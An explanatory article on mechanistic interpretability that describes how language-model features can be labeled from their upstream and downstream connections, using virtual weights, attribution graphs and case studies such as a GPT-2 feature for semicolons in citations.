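# Explaining a language model's features by their connections to other labeled features

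## What does it mean to explain a feature by its connections?

Explaining a feature by its connections is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out. While a language model runs, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers can split this activity into many small units called features, which often correspond to something recognizable, such as Polish surnames or the color green. Features don't come with names, so researchers usually name a feature by looking at texts on which it is active. They can instead look at its connections, which are the words and other features that activate it and the words and features it affects in turn.

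### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. These models are transformers, and much of the work on features relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

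An embedding table at the bottom of the model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (hundreds in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. An unembedding table at the top turns the final total into logits. The stream does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel. A layer "writes" to it by adding a vector, and a later layer "reads" from it by measuring how far the stream points in certain directions.

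Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. The MLP processes each position separately, using a layer of simple units called neurons.

Researchers label features rather than neurons because many neurons are active in several unrelated contexts. The likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, wider network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, again with few features active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers.

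Every feature of this sort has two vectors and a fixed offset. In the transcoders that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained, a feature with encoder vector e, decoder vector d and offset b does the following to an incoming vector x:

- activation: a = max(0, e · x + b)
- output: a × d

The dot product e · x is large when x points the same way as e. If the sum is negative, the activation a is zero and the feature adds nothing to the output. Otherwise, the feature fires with strength a and adds a · d to the output. The encoder vector therefore determines whether the feature fires, and the decoder vector what it adds when it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) stress that these are distinct operations, and that a feature may have a readable pattern in its encoder or its decoder without having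 one in both.

### How features usually get their labels

The automated labeling procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-4 label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran GPT-2 over many texts and recorded where each neuron fired. They then gave GPT-4, the explainer model, the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly (its activation examples) and asked for a short description. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text, and took the correlation between the predicted and true activations as the score. OpenAI's summary of the project, published under the same title, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

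Sparse features turned out to be easier to label than neurons, and the same procedure worked on them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and showed the explainer model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long. Most of their scoring methods test whether a second model can use the label to tell excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't, rather than having it predict exact activation strengths. When shown only the strongest excerpts, the explainer model tends to write a specific label that misses the feature's weaker activations, but when the excerpts are drawn evenly from every strength, the label can become too broad to be informative. The procedure spread partly because of its low cost. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline,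 estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

In 2026, researchers still label features from the texts that activate them, and they commonly add the output tokens that each feature affects. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, call labeling from activating texts the standard pipeline. They give their explainer model five such texts per feature, plus the tokens whose logits the feature most promotes and most suppresses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) lists the same two kinds of evidence as its standard descriptors. Patel and colleagues instruct their explainer model to treat the activating texts as the primary evidence and warn it that the output tokens can be noisy.

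### One label, three questions

Suppose a feature has the label "green". The label could be a claim about which texts the feature fires on, what inside the model makes it fire, or what the feature changes once it has fired. People tend to confuse these claims, and the usual scores test only the first.

A hypothetical feature shows how much the answers can differ. On a large sample of web pages, it fires on the word "of" in phrases like "two cups of", "a pinch of" and "three tablespoons of". An explainer model given those excerpts would reasonably write "the word 'of' in recipes". But suppose that an attention head carries information forward from the previous word, and that the feature's encoder vector responds to an earlier feature for units of measurement. Then the feature doesn't depend on cooking, and would fire just as well on "forty millilitres of" in a laboratory protocol. The label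 mentions recipes only because the sample held many recipes and hardly any protocols. On the output side, suppose the decoder vector raises the logits of "water", "flour" and "salt", and suppresses a later feature for place names, which would otherwise be active because "of" often comes before a place name ("the city of").

In that sample, the feature fires on "of" in recipes. A unit of measurement one word back makes it fire, and it moves the next word toward substances and away from places. Each is a fair description. Someone who wants to know whether the feature will fire on a chemistry text needs the description about units, and someone who wants to stop the model from finishing "a pinch of" with "salt" needs the one about substances.

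A feature's activation depends on its encoder vector e and offset b, but not on its decoder vector d. A second feature with the same e and b but a different d would fire on the same texts, just as strongly. It might make a line break more likely after the next noun, since recipes list one ingredient per line. The two features would have identical activation examples, so no one could tell them apart by reading those examples.

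Real cases look similar. OpenAI's summary gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods, which might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Adding the promoted tokens to the evidence helps here because they show part of what the decoder vector does. However, they cover only the direct route to the output. Anthropic found two "green" features with similar examples and similar promoted tokens, but only one affected the model's answer about the color of grass.

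More systematic evidence also shows that a label can fit the texts without describing the effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the GPT-4 labels from Bills and colleagues through two tests: whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that mention the concept in its label, and whether the neuron carries that concept in the model's computation. Even for the most confident labels, error rates were high on the first test, and the second showed that the neurons had little or no causal role in the model's use of the concept. Neurons are messier than sparse features, but *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the same problem for SAEs, where features with clear activation-based descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects.

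### The upstream half and the downstream half

A connection-based explanation describes a feature through the labels of the things it connects to, along with the sign and strength of each connection. Its upstream half lists the input tokens and earlier features that raise or lower the feature's activation. Its downstream half lists the later features and output tokens that the feature itself raises or lowers. For the invented feature, the upstream half would contain the token "of" and a units-of-measurement feature acting through attention; the downstream half would contain "water", "flour" and "salt" with a plus sign and a place-name feature with a minus sign. (The fixed strength of a connection between two features goes by the name of virtual weight, and one can work it out from the network's weights without running any text.)

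The upstream half describes what makes the feature fire, and the downstream half describes what the feature changes. Neither half directly states which texts the feature fires on, so readers have to infer this from the upstream half by asking which texts contain the things that activate the feature. This inference can fail if some of those things matter only in combination.

People who label features by hand already make some use of connections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the easiest features to label were those in early layers that fire on specific tokens and those in late layers that promote specific tokens. To label the more abstract features in the middle layers, they used the contexts that activate each feature, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to. Patel and colleagues concede that their automated pipeline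 does not use these connections, whereas human interpreters also look at the surrounding features.

A connection to an unlabeled feature explains nothing. Knowing that feature 4,117 excites feature 90,352 doesn't tell us what either feature represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the problem to reading a program whose variable names are missing. A reader can't understand a line like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) had already made this comparison for image models. It shows each weight next to a picture of what the neighboring neuron responds to, and describes these pictures as automatic variable names.

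Explaining a feature by its connections requires labeled neighbors, but those neighbors are features that need labels too, so the process needs a starting point. It can start at the model's input and output, because tokens already have meanings. The simplest case is the direct path from the embedding table to the unembedding table, which skips all the layers. Both ends of that path are words, so anyone can read it. Elhage and colleagues found that it tends to hold facts about word pairs, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

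Dunefsky and colleagues take a feature's encoder vector and compute its dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. This gives the feature a usable label without examining any text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends the method layer by layer, so that a later feature gets candidate tokens from the earlier features that activate it most strongly. At the output end, multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding table gives the tokens that the feature directly promotes. Features in the middle layers are furthest from both the input and the output, and these are the abstract features that took Ameisen and colleagues the most effort.

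### Two hopes and two worries

One hope is that a feature's connections will give a causal account of it. Liu and Deng call activation-based labels correlational, because they record what occurs alongside a feature's activation but not what would change if someone switched the feature off. Experiments on single texts only partly fix this. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds, on one text, that a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. That text can't show whether English surnames would have worked just as well, or whether the Polish feature fires on other texts without the later one. A connection computed from the weights, by contrast, is input-invariant, meaning that it is the same for every text. But it only describes what one feature contributes to another when it fires. To show that the contribution affects the model's output, researchers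 have to intervene on the feature.

The other hope is to depend less on a sample of text. Paulo and colleagues found that in an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired during their 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, the share that never fired dropped to 1%. A feature that never fires has no activation examples and so gets no label, but its weights can be read regardless of the corpus. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the usual procedure also depends on the explainer model, which is itself a black box.

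However, the weights may mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal of reading a network like a computer program and identifies superposition as the obstacle. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Features that share so little space end up connected to one another whether or not those connections are useful, and Ameisen and colleagues found that two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they never fire together. Context matters too, since Hoang and colleagues found that few SAE features have one consistent effect across prompts. This makes it hard to explain a feature with a fixed list of downstream effects.

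The last worry is that one wrong label can lead to others. If the "units of measurement" feature really responds to any noun after a number, the mistake carries over to every feature whose label is based on it. Having many neighbors gives some protection, since a feature with ten strong neighbors can still be labeled correctly when one of their labels is wrong, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even imperfect labels let them find a good deal of structure. But that protection assumes that the errors are independent, and labels that come from the same explainer model and the same corpus can easily be wrong in the same way. And if the neighbors were labeled from activation examples, the new label still depends indirectly on a text sample.

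## How is the strength of a connection computed?

A feature in the middle of a model has some connection to almost every feature before and after it, so a list of its neighbors is useful only if it is ranked by strength. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the formula that later work builds on.

### From one transcoder feature to another

Features 1 and 2 are transcoder features at the same token position, with feature 1 in an earlier layer than feature 2. Feature 1 has decoder vector d₁, and feature 2 has encoder vector e₂ and offset b₂.

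1. Feature 1 fires with strength a₁ and adds the vector a₁ × d₁ to the residual stream.
2. Other parts of the model add vectors too, so feature 2 receives a sum in which a₁ × d₁ is one term.
3. Feature 2 takes the dot product of e₂ with this sum and adds b₂. The result is its preactivation. If it is above zero, feature 2 fires with that strength.

The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. So the preactivation splits into one term for each thing in the stream, plus the offset, and the term that belongs to feature 1 is

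contribution of feature 1 to feature 2 = a₁ × (d₁ · e₂)

Only the activation a₁ depends on the text, because training has fixed both vectors in the factor d₁ · e₂. This factor, the virtual weight, is the amount by which feature 2's preactivation rises for each unit of feature 1's activation.

### An example in three dimensions

Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three dimensions. One of its features, labeled "snakes", has encoder vector (2, 1, −1) and offset −3. Two earlier features can be active on the token "python". One, labeled "the word python", has decoder vector (1, 1, 0), and the other, labeled "computer code", has decoder vector (0, 1, 3). Their virtual weights to the "snakes" feature are:

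- "the word python": (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 3
- "computer code": (0 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (3 × −1) = −2

The first feature excites "snakes" and the second inhibits it. The offset of −3 works as a threshold, since the contributions have to add up to more than 3 before "snakes" fires at all. (Assume that nothing else in the stream matters.)

| Text containing "python" | "The word python" activation | "Computer code" activation | Sum of contributions | "Snakes" activation |
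|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo guide | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Story about a programmer's pet | 2 | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Programming manual | 2 | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 |

The two virtual weights are the same in every row. "The word python" even makes the same contribution, +6, in every row, and yet "snakes" stays silent in the manual. A large positive virtual weight is therefore compatible with the downstream feature not firing, either because something else inhibits it or because the upstream feature is too weak. (At an activation of 1, "the word python" would contribute exactly 3, which isn't enough.)

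The sign of a connection also depends on the whole dot product. "Computer code" adds to the second dimension, to which "snakes" responds positively, but it adds three times as much to the third, to which "snakes" responds negatively. A feature with decoder vector (1, −1, 1) would have a virtual weight of 0, so "snakes" would not respond to it, however strongly it fired.

### The same number from the other end

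The same weight of +3 also appears in the downstream half of the explanation of "the word python", where it means that this feature pushes "snakes" up by 3 per unit of activation. A feature's upstream list comes from the dot products of its encoder vector with the decoder vector of every earlier feature, and its downstream list comes from the dot products of its decoder vector with the encoder vector of every later feature. Multiplying a later layer's encoder matrix by an earlier layer's decoder matrix gives all the weights between the two layers at once.

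The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small have 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, which makes about 600 million virtual weights for each pair of layers and about 40 billion in total. Few of these are exactly zero, because two vectors rarely lie at an exact right angle.

The two lists can rank the same connection very differently. "The word python" might be the strongest excitatory input to "snakes", while "snakes" ranks far below a feature for programming languages in the downstream list of "the word python". The downstream list also shows effects on preactivations, which may not change a feature's activation. In the programming manual, switching off "the word python" would lower the preactivation of "snakes" from −1 to −7, but "snakes" was already inactive and would remain so.

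Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, call the constancy of these weights edge invariance. They infer from it that if a feature's main upstream contributor fires on a new text, the feature will probably fire again, unless an inhibiting feature has also become active. This is a reasonable default, but its reliability depends on how complete and accurate the list of inhibitors is, and it assumes that the main contributor is enough to clear the threshold.

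### Tokens, logits, attention heads and several layers at once

The same calculation works for other kinds of connection, with a different vector at one end or an extra matrix in the middle.

| Connection | Fixed part | Part that changes with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Token to feature | token's embedding · e₂ | whether the token is present |
| Feature to feature | d₁ · e₂ | a₁ |
| Feature to output token | d₁ · token's unembedding vector | a₁ |
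| Feature to feature through an attention head | (W d₁) · e₂, where W is the head's output-value matrix | a₁ × attention score |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature to feature | (sum of the decoder vectors for the layers in between) · e₂ | a₁ |

An input token has no activation to multiply by, because it is either present or absent. A logit has no threshold, so even a small contribution to it affects the output probabilities.

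When an attention head carries information between positions, it gives the current position and each earlier one an attention score, which is a share between 0 and 1. It also multiplies whatever it copies from each position by a fixed matrix, the output-value matrix. If the fixed part of the connection between two features is 3, the upstream feature's activation is 2 and the head's score for its position is 0.8, the contribution is 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 4.8. On a text where the head mostly copies from other positions and the score is 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.6. Because the score is never negative, it can shrink the contribution but can't reverse its sign.

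Dunefsky and colleagues handle this by multiplying e₂ by the transpose of the output-value matrix, which gives a new vector that serves as an encoder vector at the earlier position. As with an ordinary feature, its dot products with token embeddings or decoder vectors show which tokens or features would activate feature 2 if this head copied them over.

They tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a year later than 37. In a late MLP, they picked the features whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts, and traced their encoder vectors back through one attention head in the layer before. The first-layer features with the strongest fixed connections had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The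 three late-MLP features that varied most raised the logits of years after the numbers that activate them and lowered the logits of earlier years.

Ge and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets and is both excited and inhibited through the same attention head. On the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a second feature, for opening brackets, supplies about 104% of the first feature's activation at a "1", 103% at the "2" and 314% at the "3". These figures exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. On average, 84% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution comes through that one head. By the "3", one bracket has closed, and a feature for "]" lowers the activation through the same head. Someone who listed only the excitatory connections would conclude that the first feature detects an earlier "[", and would miss that "]" suppresses it.

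In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. To compute the virtual weight between two features, Ameisen and colleagues add up the upstream feature's decoder vectors that write before the downstream feature reads, then take the dot product of that sum with the downstream feature's encoder vector.

Using a cross-layer transcoder changes which neighbors a feature has. With one transcoder per layer, a concept often passes through a chain of near-identical features, each amplifying the next. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that were all about Copenhagen, which their cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Such chains are unhelpful for labeling, because if a Copenhagen feature's strongest upstream neighbor is another Copenhagen feature, the connection adds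 little to the label. However, the cross-layer transcoder can also hide real steps. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features excite a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforce each other, which doesn't show up in the cross-layer version.

### Why two sparse autoencoders don't have a fixed connection

An alternative is to train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, then measure how strongly an input feature drives an output feature. That connection passes through the MLP's neurons, though, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to everything it receives.

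Suppose a neuron outputs only the amount by which its total input exceeds 5, and an SAE feature adds 2 to that input. If the other features already supply 6, the neuron's output rises by 2. If they supply 4, it rises by 1, and if they supply 1, it stays at zero. The same feature with the same activation can therefore have different effects, depending on what else is in the text. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each at a different distance from its threshold, so no single number describes the connection.

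Transcoders contain a nonlinear function as well, so it may seem that they should have the same problem. Ge and colleagues answer that a transcoder's hidden units are themselves the interpretable features. The connection starts from feature 1's activation, after its threshold has done its work, and ends at feature 2's preactivation, before the next threshold applies. Between these two points there is only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the thresholds sit in the middle of the connection, and they belong to neurons that nobody has labeled. (Two SAEs with no MLP between them don't have this difficulty. The bracket feature came from an SAE on the output of an attention layer.)

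For a single text, the strength of a connection can be measured by the gradient, which is how much the output feature changes relative to a small change in the input feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) builds its graphs of SAE features from gradient-based approximations. A large change could have a different effect than the gradient predicts. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* on one layer of Pythia-410m, using a pair of SAEs they had trained to have few strong connections between them. They lowered an input feature's activation by 1, which is a large change given the median activation of 2.5. The gradient predicted the effect on the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs.

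That is encouraging for single texts, but it doesn't show that the connection between two SAE features has the same strength on every text. Farnik and colleagues varied one feature while holding the text's other features constant. A pair of features could pass their test on two texts even if the relationship was a straight line with slope 2 on one and slope 0 on the other.

Researchers can average the gradients over many texts. This gives one number per pair of features, so they can rank a feature's neighbors without training a transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues object that the average no longer shows how important the connection is on any particular input. The average can also differ from the slope on every text. For example, slopes of 2 on half the texts and 0 on the other half average to 1, and slopes of +1 and −1 average to 0, as if the features were unconnected. The average also depends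 on which texts are used, a dependence that weights were supposed to remove.

How much this matters depends on how much the slopes vary. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* fitted fixed linear connections between SAEs before and after an MLP in the small model Pythia-70M, and reports that they account well for a large fraction of the features. Averaging the slopes may therefore cause less error than the worst cases suggest, at least in small models. With a transcoder, the weight is constant by construction, but it is uncertain how well the transcoder approximates the MLP.

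### What the formula leaves out

A virtual weight describes the transcoder exactly but the model only approximately, because the derivation replaces the MLP's output with the transcoder's, and the two aren't equal. In the largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Errors in early layers also feed into later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model at once, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original model was more than 80% confident.

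This calculation also omits normalization. Before each attention part and each MLP, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate for each input by comparing the vector's length before and after. At a given position, the same positive constant applies to every direct contribution to a feature, so it changes their size relative to the feature's offset but not their signs or order. If the residual stream vector were twice as long in the zoo guide, the +6 from "the word python" would shrink to +3 and "snakes" would no longer fire.

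The formula also treats the attention scores as fixed. Each head computes them separately, using its query and key projections, so a feature that mainly influences the scores may have no strong connections of the kind described here. Ameisen and colleagues seem to have found such a case when they gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each had a clear path to the output, but "National" had almost none. They suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

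The threshold isn't always a fixed offset. Some transcoders keep only the k features with the highest preactivations and set the rest to zero, so a feature can receive strong excitation and still not fire because k others received more. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same factorization to image models with transcoders of this type, and notes that the derivation holds for the set of features selected on a given input.

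d₁ · e₂ measures only the direct effect of feature 1 on feature 2. Feature 1 may also excite a third feature, feature 3, which excites feature 2. One could multiply the virtual weights of these two connections, but the product would apply only on texts where feature 3 exceeds its threshold.

### Connections on a single prompt

Several of these gaps close if the aim is to explain one prompt rather than all of them. Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They then build a "local replacement model" by replacing the MLPs with the transcoder and keeping the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values. At every layer and position, they add an error vector equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's output. With these corrections, the replacement reproduces the original model's activations and logits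 exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for that prompt, because the error vectors are specific to it.

The result is a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error vectors and the likely output tokens. The strength of an edge from feature 1 to feature 2 is again an activation times a weight, but the weight now covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes it, for transcoders that each serve a single layer, as a product of three things:

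edge = a₁ × (d₁ · J e₂)

The matrix J combines all the routes between the two features through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the direct route were the only one and there were no normalization, J would be the identity matrix and the edge would reduce to a₁ × (d₁ · e₂).

The software covers all the routes at once by running a single backward pass through the frozen model, starting from feature 2's encoder vector. This gives the corresponding vector at every earlier layer and position. The strength of an edge is the dot product of the source's output with the vector at that source's layer and position. The source's output is a₁ × d₁ for a feature, the embedding for a token and the error vector itself for an error node. The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, apart from any constant offsets, so the graph includes everything that made the feature fire. But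 error nodes have no incoming edges, so a feature that gets most of its input from them remains unexplained.

The replacement can match the original exactly on a prompt and still work differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs implied through both direct and indirect paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the results one layer later, where the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An edge is therefore decent evidence that one feature drives another on that prompt, but a long chain of edges is weaker evidence.

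The fixed weight between two features doesn't determine their edge on a given prompt. Two features with a large fixed weight have no edge on a prompt where the upstream feature is inactive. Features at different token positions can also have a strong edge through an attention head even if d₁ · e₂ is zero. The distinction is easy to miss because Ameisen and colleagues use "virtual weight" for both the fixed and the prompt-specific quantity, though they call the fixed ones "global weights" when they want to separate them.

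Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared connections in the weights with connections on a prompt for a feature in layer 20 of the model Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "all". On the prompt "The team completed all", two of the feature's strong upstream edges, from features in layers 18 and 16, were also among its strongest connections in the weights. The direct connections to tokens differed. The tokens ranked highest by the weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which makes the feature fire. The largest contribution on the prompt came from the embedding of "all" (+8.91), just ahead of the layer 18 feature (+8.03), which responds directly to that word.

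These results are consistent, because the weights rank every token in the vocabulary along the direct route only, whereas the graph ranks the few tokens in the sentence and includes what the attention heads carry. But someone labeling the feature from its token weights would have got it wrong. The graph would have led them to the right label for that sentence, but might not for another. Dunefsky and colleagues used both kinds of connection when they tried to identify features without seeing the texts. Ameisen and colleagues' TWERA is a compromise that rescales the fixed weights by how often and how strongly the two features are active together.

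## Can a person identify a feature without seeing where it fires?

A person can sometimes identify a feature correctly before reading any text that activates it. In the best-known attempt, Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on nine features of GPT-2 small, and seven of their guesses were right or mostly right. Researchers had already interpreted units in image models by looking at the units that feed into them.

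### A car is windows above wheels

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons, in a middle-to-late layer, responds to cars. That neuron's strongest inputs from the previous layer include detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place in the image, so a connection between two of its neurons is a small grid of numbers. Each number gives the effect of the earlier neuron at one position relative to the later one. The window detector excites the car neuron from the top of the grid and inhibits it from the bottom. The wheel detector does the opposite, and the car-body detector excites the car neuron mostly from the bottom. A person who has seen a car from the side can recognize this layout. *Visualizing Weights*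 presents the same neuron another way, by generating a picture for each position of what all the inputs there respond to together. The pictures show windows in the upper cells and wheels in the lower ones.

*Visualizing Weights* also connects neurons in non-adjacent layers using "expanded weights", which it computes by multiplying the weights along the way and ignoring the thresholds in between. One neuron detects black-and-white patches in the center of its view, and its five strongest inputs all compare black-and-white with color. The expanded weights to the layer before those inputs show more simply that the neuron responds to a lack of color in the center.

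This shortcut fails where the thresholds matter. Suppose a neuron detects the edges of objects by responding to fine texture on either side. Fine texture on the left excites one of its inputs and inhibits another, and fine texture on the right does the reverse. If the left side's connection to the neuron is +3 through the first input and −3 through the second, the neuron still responds to texture there, because the inhibited input stays at zero instead of going negative and only the +3 gets through. But the expanded weight adds the two connections to get 0, which wrongly suggests that the neuron ignores fine texture. *Visualizing Weights* reports this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

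Researchers could interpret the car neuron largely because they could interpret its neighbors. For any neuron, they could generate an image that activates it strongly, and they could usually see at a glance what the image showed. Position helped too, since windows above wheels suggest a car more strongly than windows and wheels in any arrangement. InceptionV1 also has no attention heads, so information takes the same routes for every image. Each of these neurons also responds to one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues point out that if two neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the connection between them is effectively 25 connections that no one can consider separately.

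The car neuron's outgoing connections are much harder to interpret than its incoming ones. InceptionV1 spreads the car information over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, and that layer has no pure car detector. Someone who saw only the outgoing connections might well guess that the neuron had something to do with dogs.

The researchers read only the largest weights, and *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that the many small ones could also be important to the explanation. It suggests that networks with fewer connections might be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forcing most of the weights to zero during training. The parts responsible for simple tasks often contained neurons for natural concepts, with a small number of readable connections between them. This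 method requires training a new model, but Gao and colleagues also report preliminary results suggesting that it can be adapted to explain existing ones.

Nobody identified the car neuron without seeing what activates it. Olah and colleagues had other ways to find out what a neuron responds to, including generated images and photographs that activate it, and they used the connections to explain how the network builds the response. For neurons that detect curves, they tested their reading of the weights by setting all the weights by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that they understood the weights, but they already knew what the neurons detected. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes understanding all the neurons first and then the weights between them, whereas a blind study has to use the weights to work out what the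 neuron detects.

### The semicolon feature

Dunefsky and colleagues took features from the transcoder for the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Their rules hid the tokens of every text, so they could refer to a text or token only by its number. They could still run the model on the hidden texts and see which features fired, how strongly, and how much each contributed to another. They could also look at anything computed from the weights alone, including the vocabulary tokens that would most activate a first-layer feature.

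They therefore used activations as well as weights. They used the activations to see which connections were in use on a given text, and the weights to help work out what the connected features meant.

For one of the features, number 355, they requested a list of the texts on which it fired most strongly. They started with text 5701, where it fired with a strength of 11.91 on token 37. A program then traced the largest contributions to this firing back through the model, keeping only the most important paths at each step. Some contributions came from token 37 itself and others from tokens 31, 35 and 36.

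| Token number | What contributed | What the weights connected it to |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A first-layer feature | An opening parenthesis |
| 35 | A seventh-layer feature | Two first-layer features, one for Slavic surname endings ("kowski", "chenko") and one for English surnames ("Hawkins", "Robertson") |
| 36 | A first-layer feature | Years such as 1971 and 1973 |
| 37 | Two first-layer features, and a seventh-layer feature that they excite | Semicolons |

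To interpret the seventh-layer feature at token 35, the researchers also looked for the first-layer features with the strongest fixed connections to it. These responded to two kinds of surname, which suggested that the seventh-layer feature responds to surnames in general, not only to the one in the hidden text.

The hidden text had an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order. They guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside academic citations, as in "(Hawkins 1971; Robertson 1973)". A second text gave a similar pattern, with the same seventh-layer semicolon feature, a parenthesis and a year. A first-layer feature for tokens like "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" (an academic publisher) also made a small contribution, which fitted the guess.

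When the researchers then looked at the texts, they found that the feature fired most strongly on semicolons in academic citations, as they had guessed. It also fired more weakly on semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, so their guess was too narrow. Explainer models make the same mistake when they see only a feature's strongest excerpts, and the cause is probably the same here, because the researchers chose their texts from the top of the list. A semicolon and a parenthesis may be enough to pass the feature's threshold, with the surname and year making it fire more strongly.

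The test was not completely blind, because by the end the researchers had reconstructed a good part of the hidden text. They could do this because many first-layer features are in effect detectors for single tokens. I think it is only half right to object that they were therefore reading a partial activation example, since an ordinary activation example shows dozens of tokens and leaves the reader to guess which of them matter.

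 The traced connections picked out the four that did.

### Seven out of nine

Feature 355 was one of nine case studies by Dunefsky and colleagues. They did two under the rules above and seven under stricter ones, and counted five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures.

Even if the nine features are a fair sample of their layer, seven successes out of nine are compatible with a true success rate between about 40% and 97%. If only the five clear successes count, the range is about 21% to 86%. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how often the method works, but much better evidence that it can work at all, because a guess as specific as "semicolons in academic citations" is very unlikely to be right by luck.

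The failures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because some features have no simple description, and a person who read their activation examples would fail too. To tell whether the method is weak or the features are difficult, someone would have to label the same nine features from their activation examples. A third party would then have to grade both sets of guesses, since the researchers judged their own.

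The researchers were also unusually well placed to interpret the connections, because they had trained the transcoders and devised the tracing method. In the semicolon case, the connections pointed to a parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, which the researchers recognized as a citation because they write papers. A reader who had never seen that citation style might not have been able to label the feature from the same evidence.

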